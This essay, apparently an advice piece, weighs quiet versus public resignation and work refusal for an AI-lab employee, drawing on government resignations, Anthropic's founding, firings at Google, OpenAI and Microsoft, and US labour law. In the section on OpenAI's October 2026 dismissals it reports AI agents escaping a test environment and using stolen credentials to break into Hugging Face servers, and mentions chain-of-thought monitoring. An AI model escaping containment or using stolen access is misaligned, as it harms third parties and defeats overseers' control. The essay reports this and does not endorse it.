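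Confidentiality limits what Ruth can prove. If she published the project plan, the company could talk about the leak instead of the plan, and colleagues who agreed with her might hesitate to say so. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, did not quote anyone's private words without permission, and he reminded readers that they could not verify his descriptions of private conversations. An employee who resigns with this much care depends more on colleagues to back up her account.

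### Whether anyone should work at these companies

People worried about AI risk also disagree about whether anyone should take these jobs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) gives the view of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's complicated" and depends on the role, the type of work and the company. The organisation revised its advice in May 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about working for these companies.

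Elmore's answer a year later was a flat no. In 2016, when the companies were small and newcomers might shape their standards, she had favoured trying to get safety people into OpenAI. She thought this chance had gone by the time ChatGPT appeared, because the companies then had a valuable product and a race to win. She was most troubled by the silence of people who worked at a lab, hoped to, or had friends there. She thought they would do more good by saying publicly that nobody should train ever bigger models before knowing they would be safe.

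Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to her post, called this advice overstated and likely harmful. He had not seen lab employees inevitably become corrupted, and he suspected that people seeking jobs in AI policy felt more pressure to keep quiet. He added that working at a lab, now or in the past, could give someone deeper knowledge and a better platform. Another commenter, calebp, listed other benefits of working at a lab, including the chance to steer a company during a critical period, do well-funded safety research and influence how the company deploys its models, but said these might not outweigh the costs.

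Much of this dispute comes from disagreement about what could still make AI development safe. Elmore pointed to past nonproliferation treaties as evidence that countries can coordinate, and considered coordination more achievable than solving alignment. Cotton-Barratt thought a pause would be harder to secure than any of those treaties because AI is so economically valuable. He put more hope in scientific consensus and in new tools for reasoning and coordination. If Elmore is right, a worried researcher is probably more useful as a public critic, but if Cotton-Barratt is right, some research inside the labs could help bring about the agreement they both want.

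People can take a lab job without approving of the race. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought humanity was handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible, according to the summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Carlsmith thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, partly because a leading company can set good industry practices and share credible evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he also thought joining could be right even if the company did harm overall, provided his own work there did good.

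Carlsmith conceded that joining Anthropic would signal some endorsement of the company, so he published his disagreements with it. Before joining, he agreed to get the company's approval for what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If the job still kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

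## The case for leaving without a statement

Ruth may agree with her company's public critics but not want to join them. She has worked beside her team for eighteen months, and if she publicly calls the project reckless, her teammates will think she is calling them reckless too. Their friends will ask why they still work there. Ruth can spare them this by telling her manager why she is leaving and not talking to reporters.

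She might also be wrong. She knows one project well and the rest of the company mostly by hearsay, and colleagues who have read the same plans think they can control the model. She can leave simply because she has decided that she shouldn't build the model herself, but to publish a statement she has to be confident enough to ask strangers to trust her judgement over her colleagues'.

Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, defended government officials who resigned quietly for this sort of reason. One of them, Dean Acheson, left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy. Acheson made his disagreement plain to Roosevelt, but didn't think he had the right to cripple an elected president's policy with a sensational public debate. Ruth can be as modest as Acheson, but only part of his argument applies to her, because voters didn't elect her company's chief executive and can't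 remove him.

Confidentiality is another reason for silence. It would limit what Ruth could say in her statement, and the company couldn't answer her fully without revealing secrets of its own. Shapiro thought that presidents in this position often end up discrediting the person who resigned. Ruth may reasonably prefer to send a complete memo to executives who are allowed to read it.

An employee may leave quietly to protect her own future. A nondisparagement clause may put her money at risk if she criticizes the company, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024, and only a few companies do the kind of work she is trained for. She may also hope to keep some private influence, since former colleagues are more likely to ask her advice if she hasn't embarrassed them, at least while her knowledge is current.

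### What the company hears and what the public hears

If Ruth tells her manager that she is leaving because of the AI-research model, the company receives a specific objection, and executives can change the project without seeming to give in to a public campaign. They can also file her memo and carry on, and nobody outside the company will ask what they did about it. If she sends the cheerful template email instead, executives won't learn that she objected.

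When an engineer leaves quietly, outsiders learn only that she has left, whatever message she means to send, and the company can suggest a better offer or any other reason that suits it. In *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, the law professor Benjamin Davis (2017) thought the power of a quiet resignation lay "in what is unsaid". That may be true of a cabinet secretary, whose departure sends reporters looking for the reason, but few reporters will investigate why one engineer changed jobs.

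Samy Bengio resigned as a research manager at Google in April 2021, after the disputed departure of Timnit Gebru and the firing of Margaret Mitchell. The two women had led the company's Ethical AI team and reported to him. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) quoted his farewell email, in which he wrote that leaving "this wonderful team" was "really difficult" and that he looked forward to his next challenge. He did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. Google confirmed the resignation but declined to say more, according to The Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team*.

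Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* cited anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that the firings had influenced his decision. But Google had also reduced Bengio's responsibilities that February by giving the ethics team to another manager, and Android Central's *Ex-Google AI manager heads to Apple after Timnit Gebru controversy* reported that he was going to Apple. Bengio could have written the same email because of an objection, a smaller job or a good offer, and all three may have played a part.

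Readers leaned towards interpreting Bengio's email as an objection partly because he had already written on Facebook, in December 2020, that he was stunned that Google had removed Gebru without consulting him. Ruth has posted nothing similar, so nobody could interpret her email in the same way.

Friends who explain a departure can also leave people confused about the reasons for it. Charles Frankel, an assistant secretary of state, resigned in November 1967, writing in his letter only that he wanted to return to private life. His associates told reporters that the Vietnam War dismayed him but that his main reason for leaving was Congress's failure to pay for educational and cultural attachés abroad, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Official Resigns in Dismay*.

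A warm farewell can be worse than silence for someone with an objection. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that its leaders would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, in a statement that investingLive reproduced. Fortune (2024) contrasted this with Kokotajlo, who had said he resigned after losing confidence in the company, and noted that "What did Ilya see?" had become a common refrain among people who follow AI. Sutskever may have meant what he said. But if Ruth wrote something similar, she would be vouching for a company she distrusts, and it could quote her whenever she later criticised it. She can thank her team without endorsing the company, and decline to supply a quotation for its announcement.

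### The founders of Anthropic

The best-known quiet departure from an AI lab led to the creation of a rival lab. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". They planned a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to a staff meeting, in which he thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said they shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

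Most readers would have concluded that Amodei preferred research to products. Some people who followed AI safety closely thought worse of OpenAI because they noticed how many of its safety-minded staff were leaving, though they could not have concluded much from one departure.

The founders were still polite fifteen months later, and neither Daniela nor Dario Amodei criticised OpenAI's leaders in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela, the new company's president, said that seven people had moved over from OpenAI to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who shared a vision. Dario said that they had started making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted one devoted entirely to it.

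Others had meanwhile offered their own explanations. Matuschak's note *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In late 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied that the group had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, or that they had opposed commercialisation. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than a talking point for recruiting.

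Amodei became blunter over time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said the founders "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", but declined to go into detail. He was plainer in June 2026, about five and a half years after he left, when Business Today (2026) reported his remark that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust.

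By then, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff, so this account of its origins was also good advertising. An article in To Vima confirmed the founders' concerns about safety but also described hurt feelings and rivalry over power and credit. Both accounts can be true, but outsiders could have weighed them more easily in January 2021, when memories were fresh and Anthropic had nothing to sell.

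Amodei defends leaving this way by saying that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. He thinks a dissenter does better to start a company whose good practices others will copy. His example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards as models become more dangerous. He says other companies adopted similar policies within months. The founders needed investors and recruits, and a public quarrel with OpenAI might not have helped them find either.

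Anthropic's founding is the strongest example of quiet resigners achieving something, at least for people who think the company has made the industry safer. Those who think the race between labs is the main danger will see another fast competitor as harmful. The example is also a poor guide for Ruth, because Anthropic's founders raised $124 million within five months of resigning and she is unlikely to do the same.

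### What happened to officials who spoke

The best-known statistics on quiet and public resignation come from government. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the law professor Thomas Franck surveyed people who resigned from senior posts in the US executive branch during the twentieth century. They counted an official as a protester if he publicly criticised the government at any time from six months before resigning to two years after. The criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable".

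More than nine in ten left without any such criticism. Time compared their thank-you notes to the president with those of guests at a bad party who are "too polite to say so." Weisband and Franck checked who returned to office and compared the results with Britain's, and Shapiro's review gives the percentages.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
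| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

American protesters also returned to government at any level less often than quiet resigners did (11.8% against 35.8%). These figures probably describe very few people. The smallest group that fits both American percentages for protesters is 34, of whom four returned to government and one regained equal rank. In a group that size, three more returns would have raised the rate from 11.8% to over 20%.

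Weisband and Franck wanted more officials to protest, and thought the public should make protest less damaging to officials by respecting those who did. Davis took the same evidence as a reason for officials to keep quiet. He advised those who felt they had to resign to give a bland reason, such as health or family, and to keep their disagreements private.

The figures don't isolate the effect of protesting on an official's chances of returning to government. As Shapiro pointed out, a protester may have stayed out because a different president took office or because he no longer wanted a government job. The officials who left quietly also include some who had no objection and were just tired of Washington. Measuring the effect of speaking out would require a comparison of officials who had equally strong objections and differed only in whether they voiced them.

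A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, along with a salary and a place to speak. Even officials who resigned quietly regained their rank about twice as often in Britain as in the United States, which means that much of the gap between the countries has nothing to do with speaking out.

The American figures probably overstate the career harm an AI-lab employee would face for speaking out. A former assistant secretary who wants an equivalent post has only one government to apply to, while Ruth can try rival labs, start-ups, universities and non-profits, some of which would admire her for speaking out. But a company hiring for secret work may prefer someone discreet. The British figures suggest that speaking out does less harm when the speaker has a position that the former boss doesn't control. AI safety non-profits offer such positions to some former lab staff,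 though they have far fewer jobs than the labs.

The definition of a protester is awkward to apply to the AI cases. Weisband and Franck might have counted Bengio as a protester because he posted on Facebook four months before he resigned, even though his email did not state an objection. Amodei would count as a quiet resigner because his criticism came well after the two-year limit.

American officials have since become more willing to leave on principle. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) found more than one hundred principled resignations during the first Trump administration. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* listed 72 officials who resigned publicly in the months after the second administration began. Neither count gives the share of resigning officials who protested, so neither can be compared directly with the 8.7% figure.

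### Speaking later

People who leave silently can still speak later, but speaking becomes less useful with time. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, believed as early as 1965 that the war was unwinnable. He left the Pentagon in 1968 and published his regrets in 1995. In his memoir he argued that cabinet officials who resign must do so silently, and cited Dean Acheson as his model. In a piece quoted by The New Republic, the journalist Mickey Kaus replied that Acheson had resigned over monetary policy. Another 14,000 Americans died in Vietnam between McNamara's change of mind and his departure, and 42,000 died afterwards. Kaus also noted that loyalty to President Johnson could not explain why McNamara kept quiet under President Nixon, and suspected him of protecting his posthumous reputation.

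The New York Times dismissed Robert McNamara's memoir as "prime-time apology and stale tears, three decades late", in an editorial that National Review quoted. *Robert S. McNamara's In Retrospect*, a review of the book, rejects his excuse for his silence but says he did the country "a very great service" by writing it. Historians can use a confession that comes decades late, but it can no longer affect the decision it concerns.

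Ruth has much less to answer for than McNamara, but if she waits three years to speak, people will still ask why. They may suspect that she has joined a rival or wants to sell a book. A dated memo sent to the executives when she left would make it easier to answer them, because it would show that she held the same view then. If she told no one, they have only her word for it.

Waiting can both help and hurt her legal position. Confidentiality obligations often last for years after the job ends, and US trade-secret law can protect information for as long as it remains secret and valuable. But the company may publish some of what she knows, which would let her discuss it. Her own legal claims can also expire while she waits. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, generally gives a worker 180 days to complain of retaliation.

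## Whether AI companies fire employees who refuse or object

If Ruth tells her manager that she won't do a task, supporters of refusing work expect the company to hesitate before firing her, and sceptics expect it to sideline her and wait. Most of the well-known dismissals at AI companies involve people who instead argued against a decision, shared information with outsiders or disrupted the office. A company may react differently to each of these, so Ruth needs to know which cases resemble hers.

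### Declining a task

The best-known refusers in the industry are the Google engineers who refused to work on a military security feature in 2018. In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked workers who train Grok to film their own faces so that the model could learn to interpret expressions. Business Insider reported in July of that year that some workers were uneasy about a consent form giving xAI permanent rights to the footage, and that some declined. It reported no penalty for declining.

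This is only slightly reassuring for Ruth. xAI had asked for consent, so it must have expected some people to refuse, and a project with many volunteers can proceed without any one of them. The workers who declined were also protecting their own likenesses and weren't accusing anyone else of wrongdoing. Ruth, by contrast, would be refusing to lead a project her manager had assigned her, on the ground that nobody should build it. And in September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the staff who label its training data, saying it wanted more specialists. If some of the people who had declined were among them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the refusal had counted against them.

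Timnit Gebru's position was closer to Ruth's. She had written a paper with Margaret Mitchell and others about the risks of large language models. Grant and colleagues reported that Megan Kacholia, a senior Google manager, met Gebru in November 2020 and demanded that she retract it. Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and on what grounds, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in the research division to complain about how Google treated them.

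Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her group email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts her departure raised among staff, but did not say Google had been wrong to end her employment. Supporters of refusal predict roughly this loss of trust, though it did not get Gebru her job back.

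Gebru's case also shows a risk in giving the company a deadline, because her conditional offer to leave allowed Google to remove her without calling it a dismissal. If an employee tells her manager in March that she will resign in June unless the project changes, he can accept the resignation that day. She would do better to tell a friend outside the company about the deadline and keep it from her manager.

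### Arguing against a decision

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, was responsible for rules on how people may use its products. She opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT and told colleagues that she doubted its protections for children. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired her in January, after a leave of absence, for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

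Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is true. A company has good reasons to keep a discrimination complaint confidential, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking whether the complaint is true. The timing is weak evidence, because a vice president for policy is expected to object to product plans and probably does so most months.

Employees have objected in large groups with no reported dismissals. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Firing that many researchers would stop much of a company's work. But signing a petition doesn't involve refusing work, so the lack of reported dismissals doesn't show what would happen if 394 people refused to train the next model.

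### Sharing information

Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, about five weeks after locking her out of her work account. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about the treatment of Gebru. Both statements could be accurate, because an employee who collects evidence that a colleague is being mistreated can break a rule that applies to everybody.

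OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. They wrote that it wasn't clear what information either man had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign spies, and after a security incident he shared it with members of the board. Human resources then gave him a warning. Some months later OpenAI fired him over a different document, a set of safety and security ideas he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the sensitive parts first and that colleagues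 often shared such drafts. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

If his account is right, OpenAI fired him because of both his objection and the stated offence. The company could tolerate a critic who kept to the rules, and might have forgiven a popular employee for sharing a draft, but it would not forgive a critic for doing so. The only evidence for this is his own memory of what he heard while he was being fired.

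### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Two and a half years later, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in a very similar dispute. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni researched whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

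In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and made Korbak its technical contact. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. METR published its report in late August. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI that cited new reporting and research suggesting the company might have limited the audit. What OpenAI's staff told METR was therefore already sensitive.

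On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were alleged to have shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

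A week later, on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on its safety work. They denied leaking the concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model that The Information had published on 1 September, and denied any misconduct in dealing with METR. They said they had followed "the working norms of the time". They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, and worried that it would use their dismissals to justify giving METR less access or ending its work.

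Each of them also posted an individual account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The company told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". He protested that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to that mailbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to ABC News, the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting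 safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI responded on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted its claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said that it had not dismissed the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it still gave no details and did not connect the misconduct with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

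Korbak's account and the public statements could both be true, though they seem to conflict. He says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and the company could count that as mishandling information while sincerely denying that it fired him for cooperating with an audit. Whether that distinction is honest depends on what he sent and what OpenAI had authorised him to send, which neither side has published. Wang's account is harder to put in the same category, because reading an executive's email is different from giving documents to an outsider. OpenAI used one phrase for all three people's alleged offences, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any two of them did the same thing.

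Written policies may also have been stricter than everyday practice. Safety researchers often need comments from outside experts, and busy teams develop habits about what they can send them. If OpenAI had long allowed those habits and then enforced the written rule, its policy could be as clear as it claims, and the three could still be right that they behaved normally. In 2024, Aschenbrenner said much the same about sharing drafts. To judge these claims, it would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material but had not annoyed anyone.

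The dismissals reportedly frightened colleagues. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former co-workers were now "afraid to speak" and were "left guessing where the line is". Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. These accounts come from people with a grievance, though they were well placed to hear from friends at the company. Forlini also found that people inside OpenAI were still arguing about the dismissals, so at least some employees were willing to discuss them. It's too early to say whether the fear will fade while the distrust lasts, as defenders of refusal predict.

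None of the three had refused any work, so their dismissals don't directly test the bet that a company won't fire someone who refuses. But that bet relies on executives being reluctant to fire respected safety staff when it would look bad. OpenAI fired three at once, two of whom had worked on an investigation of its own failure, weeks after a senator had questioned its openness. It got predictably bad headlines and did not back down. Ruth is less well known than any of the three, so she should not expect her reputation to protect her.

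### Disrupting the workplace

Companies have acted fastest against protesters who interrupted other people's work. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protest, counted about fifty firings in all.

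Google said that protesters had physically obstructed colleagues and kept them out of its facilities. The group replied that some of those fired had only been standing nearby. Google maintained that it had confirmed that each person fired was involved in disruptive activity. In a memo that week, Pichai also told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", which covers much more than physical obstruction.

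Microsoft employees held similar protests in 2025 over the company's sales to the Israeli military. On 4 April Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, interrupted a speech by the head of Microsoft's AI division at the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebration. Another engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a later session with the chief executive. Aboussad said she did not want to write code that helped kill Palestinians. Microsoft fired her within days for misconduct and told her she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager. Agrawal had already given notice that she would leave on 11 April, but Microsoft made her resignation effective immediately, as Google had done with Gebru. Microsoft fired another engineer in May for interrupting a speech, and several more employees in August after protests on its campus and a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

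These cases are weak evidence of what Microsoft or Google would do to someone who declined a task in a private meeting. Almost any employer would remove a person who occupied an executive's office, whatever the cause. Microsoft's advice to Aboussad suggests that it prefers private objections like Ruth's, but it may still insist that an employee who objects privately do the work.

### Known cases of sidelining

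Sidelining occasionally becomes public when the employee is already prominent. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton helped organise the November 2018 walkout, in which thousands of Google employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April they told colleagues that Google was retaliating. Whittaker, who had also campaigned against the company's military work, said she would have to give up her research on AI ethics to stay. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would lose half her team. Google denied retaliating against either of them, and both had left by the end of July 2019.

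Google may also have meant to push out Samy Bengio when it took the Ethical AI team away from him, two months after his Facebook post about Gebru. It might have reorganised the team anyway, since it had just lost one of the team's leaders and was about to fire the other. But if Google did want him to leave, it succeeded without firing him, so there was no dismissal for anyone to protest against.

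These examples fit the sceptics' prediction better than the dismissals do. They also suggest that sidelining may not last long, because an employee with other offers will often leave once she loses the interesting work. Her departure will then look like an ordinary change of job.

### Why the cases cannot give a firing rate

Press reports overrepresent dismissals, as they do resignations, because a tolerated refusal rarely becomes news. If a manager gives an employee's project to a colleague and finds her something else to do, there is no event to report, and neither of them has much reason to call a journalist. A dismissal is a distinct event that leaves an aggrieved person free to talk and a company under pressure to comment.

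Press reports could look the same whether AI companies fired 10% or 60% of the employees who refused work. Suppose that 100 employees refuse work in one year and the companies fire ten of them. If the press reports eight of those dismissals and two of the ninety tolerated refusals, readers will see that companies fired eight of the ten employees in the reports. If the companies instead fired sixty employees but paid most of them to keep quiet, the press might still report only eight dismissals and two tolerated refusals.

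Even a change at the top of a safety team can go unnoticed for weeks. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's team preparing for catastrophic risks, gave up the role in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. The public learned of it about three weeks later, when he announced it on LinkedIn. He presented the move as a return to building things after years in management, and there is no sign that he had objected to anything. But a less visible change, such as an engineer no longer being invited to planning meetings, would probably never become public.

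Dismissals can also go unreported. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at the same time, apparently for the same kind of offence, but many more people know about Aschenbrenner's dismissal because he gave a long interview about it. Someone who needs a reference or has signed a nondisparagement clause may say nothing. A manager can also cite poor performance when firing an employee who refused work, and the employee may not want to tell her next employer why her performance was supposedly poor.

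Employees have feared retaliation. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported on a letter in which more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after other processes have failed. All of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. We can't infer from their caution how often companies punish critics. Had they signed openly, some of them might have shown that an employee can criticize her company publicly and keep her job.

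An anonymous survey could provide better evidence by asking current and former staff whether they had ever declined work on moral grounds and what happened next. A company could also publish how many refusals it receives and how it resolves them, though a company that fired many refusers would be unlikely to volunteer this information.

### The reasons companies give

The known cases can't say how often companies fire refusers, but they do show how companies explain themselves when a critic leaves.

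| Case | What the employee did | Employee's account | Company's stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined a task or instruction** | | | | |
| xAI staff, 2025 | Declined to film their faces | Unease about rights to the footage | None needed; xAI had asked for consent | No reported penalty |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Resisted an order to retract a paper and set conditions for staying | Google fired her | It accepted her resignation | She left immediately |
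| **Argued or campaigned internally** | | | | |
| Whittaker and Stapleton, Google, 2019 | Helped to organise a staff walkout | Google cut their roles in retaliation | It denied retaliating | Both left within months |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Opposed erotic content in ChatGPT | The accusation against her was false | Sex discrimination | OpenAI fired her |
| **Shared or collected information** | | | | |
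| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Searched her messages for evidence of discrimination | She was raising concerns about inequity | Breaches of conduct and security rules | Google fired her |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Sent a security memo to the board and a draft to outsiders | The memo was a major reason | Leaking | OpenAI fired him |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Dealt with METR as its technical contact | Talking to METR was his job | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI fired him |
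| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Had access to an executive's email | OpenAI granted the access and failed to remove it | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI fired her |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Worked with other companies on monitoring | He removed sensitive details before sharing | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI fired him |
| **Disrupted the workplace** | | | | |
| Project Nimbus protesters, Google, 2024 | Held sit-ins | Some were only bystanders | Impeding colleagues' work | Google fired about fifty |
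| Protesters, Microsoft, 2025 | Interrupted speeches and occupied an office | They opposed sales to the Israeli military | Misconduct and breaches of policy | Microsoft fired several |

No company in the table said that it had removed anyone for holding or expressing a moral objection, and OpenAI expressly denied it in each of its three disputes. Companies that fired only people who had really misbehaved would say this, but so would companies that looked for misbehaviour by people they already wanted to remove, since a sensible lawyer would advise them not to say they had fired someone for her conscience. Only a comparison with employees who broke the same rules without criticising anyone could show which explanation is right, and the companies hold those records.

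Firings over the sit-ins are the easiest to judge, because there were witnesses and both sides agree that the sit-ins took place. Firings over information handling are the hardest, and this is the reason OpenAI has given most often for firing safety researchers. People in these jobs see secrets every day and discuss their work with outside experts, so a determined investigator could probably find a breach by many of them. This gives an employer a lot of discretion over whom to fire, even if it has never abused it.

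A refusal gives the company a simpler reason to fire someone. If Ruth's manager wants to fire her for declining the AI-research project, he can truthfully say that she would not do her job, and under at-will employment he doesn't have to give a reason at all. Companies therefore have an acceptable way to explain firing someone for simply declining a task, even though no such firing is well documented. They may usually prefer to reassign people who refuse, or they may fire them and record it as poor performance.

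Ruth can make the other reasons harder to use. She can refuse in a meeting instead of at a company celebration, and keep the project plan off her personal laptop even if she expects to need it as evidence. She should also ask before sending a draft to an outside expert, even if her colleagues send drafts without asking. After she speaks to her manager on Monday, she can send him a short email through the company's system, recording which project she declined and which work she offered to continue. If he complains in May about her output, she can ask him which of those tasks she failed to do.

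## What law and employment contracts protect

Ruth's email to her manager would prove which work she refused and which she offered to continue, but it would not give her a legal claim. A US company can usually fire an engineer for declining lawful work, even if her reasons are sincere. The exceptions depend on details she might not think about, such as whether she kept doing her other tasks. Several of the rules were changing in late 2026, so an employee about to rely on one needs a lawyer.

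### Refusing to break the law

Courts have long made an exception to at-will employment for people who refuse to commit illegal acts. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a man said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices, and the California Supreme Court let him sue. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law.

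Training a model to do AI research is legal. California courts expect a claim like Tameny's to rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation, not on a belief like Ruth's that nobody can control the model.

A newer state law, SB 53, may give Ruth a better argument. Since 1 January 2026 it has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Suppose her company promised in its framework to test its controls before any such training run, then skipped the test. Ruth could then say she had refused to take part in a violation of state law. She would need to identify the broken promise, so she should read the framework before she talks to her manager on Monday.

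### One engineer, then five

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* gives the example of workers without a union who walked out because their workplace was too cold. In 1962 the Supreme Court agreed with the Board that their employer could not fire them for it.

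The Act doesn't cover supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to exercise certain other powers over them. A senior title alone doesn't make an engineer a supervisor, but a project leader who assigns the team's work and answers for its mistakes may well be one. Ruth's manager has asked her to lead the project, so she might lose the Act's protection if she accepts.

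An employee who declines a training run alone may still be engaged in concerted activity under the National Labor Relations Act if she is trying to get her colleagues to act, but not if she objects only for herself. Since the *Miller Plastic* decision of August 2023, the National Labor Relations Board has judged this from all the circumstances, according to its *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*. People who complain alone often lose. Bloomberg Government's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026) reported that the Act did not protect a factory worker who resisted compulsory overtime. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026) described a ruling a day earlier against an Apple software developer who sent colleagues mass emails and Slack messages about her personal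 issues with management.

Suppose four colleagues join Ruth, and the five tell their manager that they won't work on the training run but will carry on with everything else. They are clearly acting together, but this is also a partial strike, which the Act generally doesn't protect. Landry (2016), following the Board, defines a partial strike as refusing to do part of one's assigned duties or to work part of the day.

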